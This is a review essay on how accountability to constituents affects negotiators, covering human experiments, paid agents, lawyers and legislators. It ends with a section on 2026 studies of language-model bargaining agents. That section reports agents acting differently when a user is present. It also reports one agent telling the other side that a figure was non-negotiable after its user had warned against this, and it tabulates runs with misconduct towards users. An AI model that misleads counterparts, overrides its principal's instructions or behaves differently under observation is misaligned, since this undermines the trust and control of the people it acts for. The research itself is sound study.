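The best-known exception is Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's 1984 experiment, *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword*. It varied whether negotiators had to answer to constituents and whether they expected to cooperate with the other negotiator afterwards. Accountability made negotiators more contentious and worsened joint outcomes when they expected no further dealings, but it improved joint outcomes when they expected to cooperate later.

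This experiment is the only one in Druckman's average with a negative effect (−0.46), which means that an accountable negotiator would yield more than an unaccountable one about 77 times in 100. Druckman's explanation is that the negotiators had a cooperative orientation, so they yielded to reach a settlement.

Pruitt and Rubin's *dual concern model* gives a different explanation. It holds that negotiators look for solutions that suit both sides when they care a lot about both their own outcome and the other side's. Simões (2011), in *Outcome and process accountability in negotiation*, applies the model to accountability. Having to answer for the result makes negotiators aim high and resist yielding. They fight if they care nothing for the other side, but if they do care, they look for trades that give the other side something without lowering their own aims.

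In the earlier example of the farm and the restaurant, a friendly farm owner who answers to nobody might split both issues and earn 50 points. An owner with partners to satisfy can't accept that so easily. If she also needs the restaurant as a customer next season, her best option is to hold firm on quick payment and offer early delivery, which earns each side 80 points.

Druckman concludes that the accountable negotiators gave in more, whereas under the dual concern model they gave in less but bargained more cleverly. These accounts could both be partly right, because the farm owner gives up her whole position on delivery when she makes this trade, and a measure of movement would count that as a large concession. An effect of −0.46 on "yielding" therefore doesn't show that accountable negotiators were soft.

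### Different ideas of good conduct

People may think cooperation is appropriate because they expect to deal with each other again. They may also have learned growing up that it is appropriate. Gelfand and Realo tested this second possibility with *collectivism*, which is how much a person emphasises interdependence with others over individual achievement. They expected the direction of accountability's effect to depend on this trait.

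They measured collectivism with 16 questions about attitudes. To get a wide range of scores, they recruited 66 Caucasian and 36 Asian American students, and the Asian American pairs scored higher on average (7.0 against 6.4). But they predicted each pair's behaviour from its score rather than its ethnicity, which makes sense because people within any group vary a lot.

The students then bargained over the advertisement, some expecting to justify the deal to a teammate and others expecting it to stay confidential. Among accountable pairs, those with higher collectivism scores were more willing to concede before the negotiation, reported more cooperative conduct afterwards, and earned more points. Among unaccountable pairs, all three relationships were reversed, and the difference between conditions was statistically significant for each measure. Pairs' impressions of their opponents followed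 the same pattern, but the difference was not quite significant.

These opposite tendencies almost cancelled out on average. Across all 51 pairs, accountability correlated only 0.07 with willingness to concede and −0.10 with reported cooperation. Researchers who hadn't measured collectivism would have concluded that accountability made little difference to behavior. Accountability's correlation with points was −0.26, just short of significance for a sample this small, which hints that it harmed outcomes, as it usually does.

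Collectivists cooperated less than individualists when nobody would find out what they had done. This is the most puzzling of the results, because if accountability merely strengthens norms, removing it should shrink the difference between the two groups, not reverse it. Gelfand and Realo suggest that privacy frees people from others' expectations and lets them act on impulses they usually restrain. They cite a 1988 study by Yamagishi, in which Japanese participants competed in a social dilemma when nobody was monitoring them. The explanation is plausible, but Gelfand and Realo added it after seeing the results.

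The experiment has other weaknesses. The students described their own conduct, and Gelfand and Realo combined their answers to six questions on matters as different as how much they had conceded, how much they had revealed about their priorities, and whether they had proposed a fair deal. This combined score had a correlation of just 0.07 with the points that pairs earned, so the cooperation that collectivists reported probably does not explain why they earned more under accountability. The sexes were also unevenly split, with men making up 15 of the 23 accountable pairs but only 12 of the 28 unaccountable ones. And the experimenters could not assign collectivism at random, so something correlated with it may explain the results.

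The second study checked the pattern with a different method and sample. 66 American and 43 Estonian students read about a negotiation over an advertisement and rated how they expected it to go, for example whether it would be cooperative or competitive, and calm or violent. Collectivists expected a more cooperative negotiation than individualists did when participants were accountable, and a less cooperative one when they were not. This usefully replicates the interaction, but only in students' expectations about an imaginary negotiation.

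Gelfand and Realo chose Estonia to provide a cultural contrast with the United States, because earlier research had found Estonians more collectivist. But the Estonian and American students in their study did not differ significantly in collectivism, which Gelfand and Realo attributed to rapid change in Estonia. Both studies are therefore evidence about differences between individuals. They do not show that accountability makes negotiators from one country gentler and those from another tougher.

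Each pair in the laboratory was two students of the same sex and ethnic background, which may have helped the collectivists see each other as part of the same group. Gelfand and Realo predicted that collectivists who face an outsider might feel obliged to compete, so that accountability would make them tougher too. Liu, Friedman and Hong (2012) also stress in-group relations in *Culture and accountability in negotiation*.

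### Answering for the process

Constituents can hold their representative accountable for the outcome, by asking what he got, or for the process, by asking how he decided what to ask for and what to give up. Most of the experiments so far concern accountability for the outcome or mix the two.

Negotiators often begin with a *fixed-pie perception*, the belief that the other side wants the exact opposite of what they want on every issue and cares about each issue as much as they do. De Dreu, Koole and Steinel reasoned that people would revise this belief if they had a motive to be accurate. In the two experiments of *Unfixing the fixed pie* (2000), they created that motive by holding some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated.

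In the first experiment, accountable negotiators became less convinced during face-to-face talks that one side's gain had to be the other's loss, and they reached more integrative agreements than those who were not accountable. The second experiment supported these results. So accountability can improve an agreement for both sides even if nobody has asked the negotiators to be nice to each other.

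Simões draws on research outside negotiation to explain why the two kinds of accountability might differ. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, decision makers accountable for outcomes were more likely to keep investing in a failing course of action than those accountable for their process. People judged on outcomes have to defend what they have already done, while people judged on process look good by weighing alternatives carefully. A negotiator who will be judged on the price may therefore cling to an opening demand that no longer makes sense. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates add that outcomes depend partly on luck and on the other side, so extra care may go unrewarded, but someone judged on their method can always improve it.

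Simões then tested accountability for the outcome and accountability for the process on 88 professional negotiators, varying the two separately. To create a cooperative climate, he told all of them to collaborate with the other side and said that the two sides would work together the next day on a task that mattered to both. He thought that outcome accountability might work much like process accountability when everyone was cooperative.

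Negotiators who were accountable only for the outcome, and those who were not accountable at all, tended to gain less than those who were accountable for the process. But both of these groups tended to divide the gains more equally. Process accountability may therefore produce a larger total but a less even division. If the division is uneven enough, the side with the smaller share could gain less than it would have without process accountability.

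The result also fits poorly with the dual concern model, which implies that people who answer for the outcome and care about the other side should be good at finding trades. Perhaps they are motivated to look for trades but miss them because they have no reason to question their assumptions. This is tentative because the sample was small, with about eleven pairs in each of the four conditions if Simões divided them evenly.

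Judging how negotiators behave doesn't always help, either. In Druckman and Rozelle's debate experiment, students became more competitive when they expected observers to judge their performance as well as the outcome. Presumably they thought a good debater defends a position firmly, whereas the negotiators in *Unfixing the fixed pie* may have thought a good negotiator understands the problem. If so, constituents who ask about the process need to make clear that they value accurate judgement, or negotiators may just try harder to look tough.

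### Authority, party roles and term limits

Letting representatives settle without going back for permission also weakens the effect. Roloff and Campion (1987) compared accountable bargainers with and without this authority. They first confirmed the usual finding that accountable bargainers make more extreme opening offers, take longer, deadlock more often, and are less satisfied with the outcome than bargainers who answer to nobody.

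Authority reduced deadlocks among accountable bargainers, though they still deadlocked more often than unaccountable ones. Compared with representatives who lacked authority, those who had it made first offers further from their group's position but ended closer to it, so the reduction apparently didn't come from giving more away. They seem to have used their freedom early in the negotiation, when there was still time to return to the group's position.

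This is good news for constituents who worry that a representative with full authority will sacrifice their interests. But authority did not eliminate all of the extra deadlocks, perhaps because a representative who can sign the deal alone still has to face the group afterwards. Sharing the burden may also help, as it did in O'Connor's negotiating teams.

Roloff and Campion also looked at *self-monitoring*, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit an audience. For the most part, it was related to bargaining only among accountable people, as one would expect if accountability gives them an audience to care about. Accountable high self-monitors stayed closer to their group's position than low self-monitors did in their first offers, but moved further from it in their final offers. Someone sensitive to an audience may be just as sensitive to the opponent. Over a long negotiation, the opponent's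 expectations could start to matter more than those of an absent group.

Elected politicians face pressure from several sources. In *Can loyal party members be flexible negotiators?*, Druckman, Parlamis and Burns (2022) recruited people online to play members of the US Congress negotiating over four budget issues. They measured flexibility as the percentage by which participants moved from their starting positions.

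In the first experiment, some participants played members of Congress who were loyal to their party, and others played more independent, "thoughtful" ones. Some represented districts where constituents consistently supported their party, and others represented mixed districts. Loyalty made people less flexible, especially on the issues they cared about most, but the type of district made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that representatives bargain harder the more their constituents support the party line, though participants may have paid little attention to a description of imaginary voters.

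In the second experiment, all participants were loyal party members. Druckman and colleagues varied whether they faced term limits and whether they acted as bipartisan coordinators or as whips, the officials who keep a party's members voting together. Coordinators moved further on the issues the other side cared about most, and so did members without term limits.

Conceding on the issues the other side cares about most is often useful, like the farm's offer of early delivery, and need not mean abandoning one's own priorities. The coordinators were assigned no less loyalty to their party, but working with the other party was part of doing their job well. That fits the norm-strengthening reading.

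The result for term limits is more surprising. If accountability simply causes competition, members without term limits should have been less flexible than members about to leave, because they can run again and so have more reason to worry about what voters and party leaders will think. But they can also expect to deal with the same opponents for years, and that prospect may have encouraged them to cooperate, as it did in Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment. The term-limits experiment can't separate this effect from that of wanting to be re-elected.

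### A direct test

If accountability strengthens norms, it should make people more competitive only where they think that others on their side want competition. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (2015) reports a test of this at the University of Southampton. The participants, all women, played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. (The paper gives 236 participants, but its test statistics fit 137 pairs, which would be 274 people.)

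Each woman sat in a cubicle, with two others on her side of the laboratory and three people on the opposite side. Some read that the three on each side were a group and would share their earnings equally, while others read that they were playing only for themselves. In the accountable condition, the women expected to meet the two others on their side afterwards and discuss their decisions. In the private condition, they expected to leave separately and keep their decisions anonymous. Each then thought for a minute, talked to the person opposite by video for a minute, and made her choice.

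The researchers also asked the women which choice they believed the others on their own side wanted them to make.

| Condition | Chose to compete | Thought their side wanted them to compete |
|---|---|---|
| In a group, accountable | 50% | 55% |
| In a group, private | 26% | 50% |
| As an individual, accountable | 14% | 14% |
| As an individual, private | 17% | 22% |

Accountability almost doubled competition between members of different groups but had no significant effect on individuals playing for themselves. It also didn't significantly change what women thought the others wanted. Whether or not they would have to discuss their choice, about half of the women in groups believed their side wanted them to compete, but those who would have to discuss it were much more likely to act on that belief.

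The women's beliefs about what their side wanted also predicted their choices more strongly when they were accountable. In the accountable condition, pairs in which both women thought their side wanted competition competed about 53 percentage points more than pairs in which neither did, other things being equal. In the private condition, the gap was 19 points and not statistically significant. Accountability did not have this effect on other motives. Women who feared the other player or wanted to earn more than her were more competitive in both conditions.

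This is the clearest support for the norm-strengthening reading, but it is not conclusive. The difference between those 53 and 19 points is only just significant (p = 0.049), and the effect of accountability on the gap between groups and individuals becomes marginal in an alternative analysis (p = 0.085). The women also reported their beliefs after making their choices, so someone who had just competed and expected to explain herself might have persuaded herself that the others wanted it.

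The test also left half of the prediction unconfirmed. If people think that individuals should treat each other fairly, accountability should have made the individual players more cooperative. Their rate of competition fell only from 17 to 14 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that the norm of fairness may have conflicted with a norm of looking after oneself. A simpler explanation is that so few individuals competed in private that the rate had little room to fall.

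The effect of accountability also depends on who the negotiator answers to. The paper cites a 2001 study by De Cremer and colleagues in which people were less competitive in a social dilemma if they expected to meet the other players. Those players would presumably prefer cooperation, whereas teammates who share the winnings may prefer a player who competes, so a negotiator who answers to both groups faces two sets of expectations.

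### Which reading fits better?

The table compares the two readings on the main results.

| Result | Accountability causes competition | Accountability strengthens expected conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most accountable representatives in Western experiments compete | Explained | Explained, if they think constituents want toughness |
| Accountability makes groups more competitive but not individuals | Not explained | Mostly explained |
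| Accountable collectivists cooperate more than accountable individualists | Not explained | Explained |
| Unaccountable collectivists cooperate less than unaccountable individualists | Not explained | Needs an extra assumption |
| Accountability raises joint outcomes when people expect to work together | Not explained | Explained, if they think constituents want a good relationship |
| Accountability for the process improves trades | Not explained | Explained only if careful thinking counts as expected conduct |
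| Authority reduces deadlocks but doesn't eliminate the extra ones | Explained, if authority eases the pressure | Explained in the same way |

The first reading can't explain Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's interaction, even if future dealings affect negotiators more strongly than accountability does. That stronger effect would explain why accountable negotiators are friendly. But both the accountable and the unaccountable negotiators in that comparison expected to work with the other side. If accountability always pushed towards competition, the accountable ones should still have been more contentious and reached worse joint outcomes.

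The same reasoning applies to time pressure. Mosterd and Rutte found that it makes representatives more competitive but makes people who negotiate for themselves less so. A constant push towards competition would make representatives tougher however much time they had, but time pressure would still affect both groups in the same direction. The norm-strengthening reading doesn't predict opposite effects either, unless a deadline reminds representatives that they are supposed to hold out.

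The second reading fits the evidence better, though the first is still a decent rule of thumb for representatives who know little about what their constituents want. But the second reading can be stretched to fit almost any result, because whether an accountable negotiator cooperates or fights, one can say she thought that was expected of her. Benton and Druckman avoided this problem by telling some representatives what their constituents wanted. Gelfand and Realo inferred expectations from a questionnaire about collectivism, and the Southampton researchers asked about them only after the choice. In a stricter test, the experimenter would ask representatives what they think is expected of them before telling half of them that they will be held accountable.

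## Do the findings hold for paid agents and in real negotiations?

The findings hold only in part. Bargaining through paid agents can waste value, but how tough the agents are depends on how they are paid. In real negotiations, the best-supported finding is that people find it harder to compromise in public. Even for this finding, most of the evidence is politicians' expectations and the outcomes of particular talks.

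### Agents who work for money

A student who represents a teammate may care what the teammate thinks of him. Economists usually try to keep this concern out of their experiments by giving the agent a contract that sets his pay for each outcome. If agents paid this way still bargain hard or waste value, social pressure can't be the only cause.

In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) asked why real negotiations often break down when people who bargain face to face in the laboratory waste very little. They suspected the reason was that agents usually conduct real negotiations. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained instead of principals. An outcome is inefficient if the joint result is below the best available, which can happen through a poor agreement as well as an impasse, so the result doesn't by itself show that agents deadlock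 more.

An agent can also win better terms. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a responder one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Proposers kept a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether they had to use one or chose to.

Fershtman and Gneezy's result may have arisen because responders found it harder to blame a proposer for an offer that someone else had made. People also use agents to commit to a limit. For example, if a buyer's agent has no authority to pay more than $100, the seller can't talk him up to $120. But commitment doesn't explain this result, because an ultimatum offer is final whoever makes it.

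Responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the arrangement, because the delegate seemed more willing to accept a tough offer. People may therefore expect a hired agent to be softer than the principal.

By contrast, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* that principals who had to hire an agent from a competitive market ended up offering responders significantly more than principals who made their own proposals. Choy and colleagues conclude that the result depends partly on the agent's contract and partly on how much power responders have to reject an offer.

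The agent's contract matters. Suppose a proposer is dividing €100 and can offer the responder €40 or €50. One agent earns 10 per cent of what the principal keeps, and another earns a flat €5 for any deal.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Principal's average, before paying the agent | Agent's average on commission | Agent's average on a flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 85% | €51.00 | €5.10 | €4.25 |
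| €50 | 95% | €47.50 | €4.75 | €4.75 |

An agent on commission prefers the tougher offer, as the principal does, but an agent on a flat fee prefers the generous one because he loses nothing by giving away the principal's money.

Agents also respond to what they think the principal wants. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set an upper or lower limit on what an intermediary could offer. After accounting for the offers that a limit ruled out, intermediaries treated it much like a non-binding suggestion. An agent told to offer no more than €50 may therefore take the limit as a hint about the right offer.

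Incentives alone can produce both hard terms and waste, but they can also produce generosity. Predicting how a paid agent will bargain requires knowing what he earns from a deal and loses from an impasse.

### Lawyers with reputations

Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that lawyers could make disputes more cooperative. Two clients who distrust each other might each hire a lawyer known for cooperating. Each lawyer would refuse to use underhanded tactics because doing so would ruin a valuable reputation, and the other side would know this.

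*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) reports an experiment with 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for them. The cooperative lawyer always cooperated, and the "gladiator" never did. A third lawyer had no reputation and followed any mixture of moves the student specified. If both students chose cooperative lawyers, each earned $5 over the ten rounds. If both chose gladiators, each earned $3. When a gladiator faced a cooperative lawyer, the gladiator's client earned $7 and the other earned $1.

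For 40 of the students, the choice of lawyer was final, and a gladiator paid better whatever the opponent chose. The other 46 could switch before play began if they had chosen a cooperative lawyer and the opponent had not. This made the cooperative choice safe, because a student whose opponent picked a gladiator could switch to one too and earn $3, the same as if he had picked a gladiator at the start.

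When students couldn't switch lawyers, 17.5 per cent chose the cooperative one, compared with 76 per cent when they could. Cooperative moves rose from 39 to 80 per cent.

However, the 80 per cent counts only the students' first choices. Nine students chose a cooperative lawyer but faced an opponent who had not, and all nine switched. When their new choices are included, about 64 per cent of moves were cooperative, according to a new calculation from the published figures. That is still far more than 39 per cent, and 13 of the 23 pairs ended up with two cooperative lawyers.

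The experiment shows that clients will choose cooperative agents under certain strict rules. Croson and Mnookin point out that clients knew every lawyer's reputation and could switch lawyers at no cost before the dispute began, but could not switch once it had begun. The lawyers were fixed strategies instead of people. A real client can press a cooperative lawyer to get tougher halfway through a case, which is the kind of pressure the accountability experiments test.

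### What lawyers did in real wage disputes

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied disputes over the pay of police officers and firefighters in New Jersey between 1978 and 1995. When a union and a municipality could not agree, each submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. The table shows how often the employer won in 814 cases.

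| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without a lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer with a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Hiring a lawyer helped either side if the other had none, but when both had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did. Both sides hired lawyers in 30 per cent of cases in 1978 and in 67 per cent in the last six years.

The gap between the two offers was no wider when lawyers were involved, which suggests that lawyers didn't make their clients' demands more extreme. From 1978 to 1983, the gap was about 0.6 percentage points narrower when the employer had a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that these lawyers moderated employers' unrealistic expectations. Employers' lawyers had no visible effect on the gap after 1983, and unions' lawyers had none in any period. The early effect is one significant result out of six estimates,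 so it could be due to chance.

The study is valuable because the money and the jobs were real, but it's a poor test of whether accountability makes people tough. A union official without a lawyer still answers to the members, so the study compares two kinds of accountable negotiation. The arbitrator also tended to choose the more reasonable offer, so even a lawyer who wants to impress his client has a reason to moderate his offer. And every case had already failed to settle, so we can't tell from the data whether lawyers make impasse more likely.

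### Electing tough negotiators

Constituents can also get a tough negotiator by choosing one. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues studied this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016). In their experiment, modelled on climate summits, 630 students at German universities played for real money.

In one version, 18 students formed six "countries" of three. Each student had €40, and one representative per country decided how much of the country's €120 to pay into a climate fund over ten rounds. If the representatives paid in at least €360 in total, an average of €20 per student, everyone kept what was left. Otherwise, everyone had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. In another version, six students played for themselves, with the same fair share of €20 each.

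The computer picked the first representatives at random, so voters' preference for tough candidates can't explain how they behaved in the first game. Relative to the target, they contributed significantly less than people playing for themselves. A third of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60 per cent of those without, but that is a difference of only four groups and could easily be chance. The representatives were also handling three people's money while their country watched, so it is unclear whether loyalty, surveillance or the prospect of an election made them hold back.

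Each country then re-elected its representative or chose another member. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed less than those who lost. After the second game, this difference was only a tendency, but the winning candidates were significantly more likely to have pledged to contribute less than their fair share. Most of them kept their promises. Countries re-elected a low contributor in 42 cases, and in 34 of these the representative contributed too little again.

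Voters, however, tended to choose candidates like themselves. Students who made selfish pledges gave 71 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, while those who made fair pledges gave 79 per cent of theirs to fair ones. Whether a constituency chooses a tough representative therefore depends heavily on who its members are.

Milinski and colleagues call the low contributors extortioners because they left the others to choose between making up the shortfall and probably losing everything. If one country pays nothing, the other five must pay €24 per person instead of €20, which leaves each person with €16. If they also pay nothing, each person has a one in ten chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. It is therefore in their interest to pay, and the members of the country that held out keep their full €40.

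By the third game, the fair representatives were making up the shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups, compared with 4 in the first. Across all versions of the experiment, low contributors did not significantly raise their contributions. This pattern fits extortion, but it also fits simple free-riding on people who had learned how much they would lose if the group failed. The researchers classed anyone who paid less than the fair share as selfish, so it is not surprising that these players earned more when their group succeeded.

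In the experiment, constituents have a reason to elect a tough negotiator, since holding out can benefit their country if others have too much to lose. But this works only while enough other countries elect less tough negotiators. *Legislators as Negotiators* (King and Zeckhauser, 1999) similarly uses a model to explain why legislators choose relatively extreme leaders to negotiate for them.

### Bargaining in public

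King and Zeckhauser also say that American politicians negotiate "in a bubble". Before 1970, Congress did not record most of its votes, and citizens could not find out how their representatives had voted in committee. By the end of the 1970s, all committee hearings and votes were open. King and Zeckhauser argue that openness makes it easier to hold legislators to account but encourages posturing and makes compromise politically risky.

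King and Zeckhauser cite an experiment by Lee Sigelman and colleagues in which voters said they wanted lawmakers to look after their long-term interests, but then rewarded those who did what constituents wanted at the moment. Real voters don't always behave this way. King and Zeckhauser note that Minnesota comfortably re-elected Senator Paul Wellstone in 1996 even though he was well to the left of many of its citizens.

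The number of failed bills is a poor measure of impasse. Only about 7% of bills introduced in the House of Representatives become law, but legislators introduce many of the others just to make a political point. A party may also refuse a compromise because it hopes for a better deal later or wants to look different from its rivals at the next election, and its constituents may support the refusal.

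Elections are a deadline for legislators, because unfinished bills expire. Mosterd and Rutte found that time pressure made representatives deadlock more, but King and Zeckhauser report that legislators are much more likely to strike bargains just before an election. This may be because voters want to see results and so prefer a compromise to nothing. That fits the idea that accountability strengthens whatever conduct constituents seem to expect, although King and Zeckhauser describe how Congress works and do not make a controlled comparison.

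In *Closed-Door Compromise*, an article for the Social Science Research Council, the political scientists Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong describe an experiment with 208 state legislators and 141 legislative staff at a conference in 2017. Participants read about a spending dispute in which legislators from the other party proposed a meeting. In one version, a local reporter would attend and report the offers and counteroffers. In the other, the meeting was private and the newspaper would report only the outcome.

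Participants thought politicians would be more likely to attend a public meeting than a private one, but less likely to reach a compromise there. Voters would learn the result either way, so the difference is about whether politicians are watched during the talks, as in the laboratory studies of surveillance. Unlike students playing a role, the participants knew the job from experience. But they were predicting what would happen in an imaginary meeting, and politicians may have their own reasons for believing that privacy makes compromise easier.

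Anderson and colleagues also describe the failed 2011 budget talks between President Barack Obama and John Boehner, the Speaker of the House. The talks began in private, but details leaked, and both sides grew wary of letting their supporters learn what they would concede. This fits the laboratory findings, though a single case can't show whether the talks would have succeeded without the leaks.

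In *Open-door or closed-door?*, David Stasavage uses a game-theoretic model to examine the benefits of public and private bargaining in international talks. He accepts that openness may help people hold officials accountable but asks whether it also does harm. A model can show how such harm could arise but can't measure how often it does.

*Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, cites evidence that states settle more often when they negotiate in private. It also argues that privacy lets them make deals at other countries' expense. Even a clear difference in settlement rates would be hard to interpret, because governments may take their easier disputes into private talks.

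Transparency can also make bargaining less competitive. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people in a competitive setting used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all communication public, competition fell and the outcomes became more equal, perhaps because it is harder to cut somebody out when everyone can hear every offer. This is compatible with the research on surveillance, because the study concerns openness among the bargainers rather than openness to constituents.

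### Which findings have outside support?

The table compares the main laboratory findings with evidence from practitioners and real negotiations.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from outside student experiments | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance discourages compromise | Legislators expect fewer compromises in public, and the 2011 talks failed after leaks | Expectations and one case |
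| Representatives concede less | Lawyers did not widen the gap between offers in New Jersey | Observed outcomes, but a weak test |
| Representatives deadlock more | No direct comparison | – |
| Constituents favour tough negotiators | Politicians fear that voters will punish compromise | Politicians' beliefs |
| Deadlines make representatives tougher | Legislators strike more deals before elections | Description, pointing the other way |

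Anderson and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of state legislators vote against compromises that would move policy towards their own position. Legislators who fear punishment from voters, especially primary voters, are more likely to do so. This doesn't prove that the fear causes the votes, because legislators with the most demanding voters may also hold the most extreme views.

None of this field evidence separates the effect of accountability from the other effects of representing someone, so it can't confirm or correct the estimate of about 0.2, which is based mostly on student participants.

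## Do AI agents bargain harder when a principal instructs or watches them?

AI agents bargain harder when a principal advises them during the negotiation, but there is little evidence that a principal's mere presence makes them tougher. Written instructions to be aggressive have had weaker and less certain effects. The main experiments all appeared in 2026, and only one compares the same agents with and without a principal they can consult.

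These agents run on language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing and which companies then train further to be useful. An agent has no job to lose and no constituents to face afterward, but three of the causes of human toughness could have counterparts in it.

Human representatives who hear nothing from their constituents tend to assume that their constituents want them to bargain hard. A language model may have learned the same assumption, or a more obliging one, from human writing about negotiation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two models from 2024 made cautious, generous offers that other copies of the same model usually accepted, while people rejected each other's offers more often.

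Explicit instructions should have a strong effect, because companies train models to follow them. The effect of observation is harder to predict. A model might act differently when a user is watching because people in its training data do, or because its training rewarded behavior that users approved of.

The table shows what each cause predicts if it works alone, compared with an agent whose principal is absent.

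| Possible cause | Principal is present but says nothing useful | Principal asks for a hard bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed preferences | No change, since the agent makes the same assumption either way | Little change if the agent already assumes toughness, more if it assumes politeness |
| Explicit instructions | No change | Tougher |
| Observation | Tougher | Tougher, but no more than with a silent principal |

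A silent principal is therefore the most useful test of whether observation matters.

### Adding a user to the negotiation

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the same negotiations with and without a user (the agent's principal). They used seven bargaining games and eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They ran each combination of game and model 100 times in each condition, for 11,200 runs in all.

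When the agent had no user, it worked from a written description of its principal's goals and limits. When it had a user, it did not see that description and had to ask the user what to aim for. It could consult the user again on any turn, and it needed the user's approval before a deal became final. The user could read the messages the agent sent to them but not the messages between the two agents. The opposing agent ran on the same model and never had a user.

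Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the users. This made thousands of runs possible, but a simulated user answers every question promptly and reasons about strategy each time, which few real customers would do.

| What the agents negotiated | Type of bargaining | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| The price of one item | Distributive | +35.8% |
| How to split $100 | Distributive | +25.9% |
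| An engineer's hourly rate | Distributive | +19.2% |
| The price of a used bicycle | Distributive | +12.4% |
| The price of a used car | Distributive | +1.4% |
| Food, water and firewood for camping | Integrative | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Books, hats and balls | Integrative | −0.7% (not significant) |

The average gain was 13.7 per cent. All five games with a significant gain are distributive under the scoring rules. The engineer and the manager also discussed the length of the contract, but this earned neither of them points. In the two integrative games, having a user made no clear difference.

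Pan and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing each payout by the highest average that either side earned in that game, so they are not ordinary percentage increases. In the first game, the item cost the seller 40 to make and was worth 90 to the buyer, so the two sides had 50 points to share. If every run ended in a deal and the two roles did equally well, a gain of 35.8 per cent would mean that the side with a user went from 25 points to about 39.

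The scoring also makes the car result look smaller than it is. A seller who accepted $12,500 scored 12,500 points, even though his minimum was $12,000. A 1.4 per cent difference in points is therefore about $175, or 6 per cent of the $3,000 between the minimum and the asking price. A similar estimate for the bicycle gives about $7, or 7 per cent of the $100 between the buyer's limit and the seller's, so the price probably shifted by a similar share of the bargaining range in both sales.

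Seven of the eight models earned between 9.6 and 19.0 per cent more on average with a user than without one. Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7 per cent more, which could be chance. It earned more with a user in three games but 22.9 per cent less in the negotiation over the engineer's rate.

### Did the other side pay for it?

In a distributive game, an agent can raise its payout only by taking more from the other side or by avoiding impasses. The paper reports payouts only for the side with the user and omits agreement rates, so it does not show directly which happened.

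Much of the extra money probably came from the other side, though the evidence for this is indirect. A run ended in impasse only when the turns ran out, and the published transcripts show a limit of 40 turns, or 20 for each agent. Agents without a user made 2.9 offers on average. If they made an offer on nearly every turn, at most about 15 per cent of their runs can have reached the limit, which is too few impasses to explain all the gains.

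Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average. By the same reasoning, up to a quarter of their runs could have ended in impasse, so they may have reached impasse more often than agents without a user. Agents earned nothing from an impasse in the distributive games, so any extra impasses must have lowered their payoffs by less than better deals raised them.

### Firmer openings and smaller steps

Agents with a user also made more demanding opening offers, by 0.30 standard deviations on average, but the effect varied a lot between games. Opening offers became less demanding when the agents were dividing books, hats and balls, and did not change significantly in two other games. Agents that made more demanding opening offers tended to earn more (r = 0.39).

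Concessions were smaller in six of the seven games and larger in the camping supplies game. On average across all seven, they were smaller by 0.37 standard deviations. If this is treated as an ordinary difference between two groups, it converts to an r of about 0.18, close to the estimate of 0.2 for human representatives.

The similarity is partly due to how the studies measure concessions. Most of the human experiments measured how far a negotiator moved in total. Pan and colleagues measured the average size of each step, dividing the total movement by the number of offers after the first. If two agents each lower their price by $20, one in two steps and the other in four, the second agent's average concession is half as large. Agents with a user made many more offers, and Pan and colleagues attribute much of the effect to this. The result therefore shows that these agents were more patient,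 but not necessarily that they conceded less in total.

Agents with a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.4 per cent of runs compared with 2.9 per cent without a user. In one case, the user called a figure a target and warned the agent not to turn it into a limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

Human negotiators use the same tactic when they claim that the boss will never agree. But some of the increase may come from agents with a user having more flexible preferences to misstate. In the item-price game, an agent without a user was told only its own side's cost or valuation and that a better price was preferable. A user who talks about targets and fallback positions gives the agent something to exaggerate. The tactic was also barely correlated with payout (0.08).

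### What does the user contribute?

The full user changes several things at once. The agent learns its goals through conversation instead of from a document, can ask for advice, and needs approval. The advice can be specific. In the camping transcript, the user told the agent to ask for all the firewood and two of the three food packages, and to give up water before anything else. A user who gives this kind of advice is more like a second negotiator than an audience.

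Pan and colleagues separated some of these elements with two other kinds of user. The passive user first passed on the written description, then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved every deal. The agent still had someone to report to, and it was not told in advance that the user would approve every deal. The opening-only user gave real guidance before the talks and was passive after that.

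| User | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

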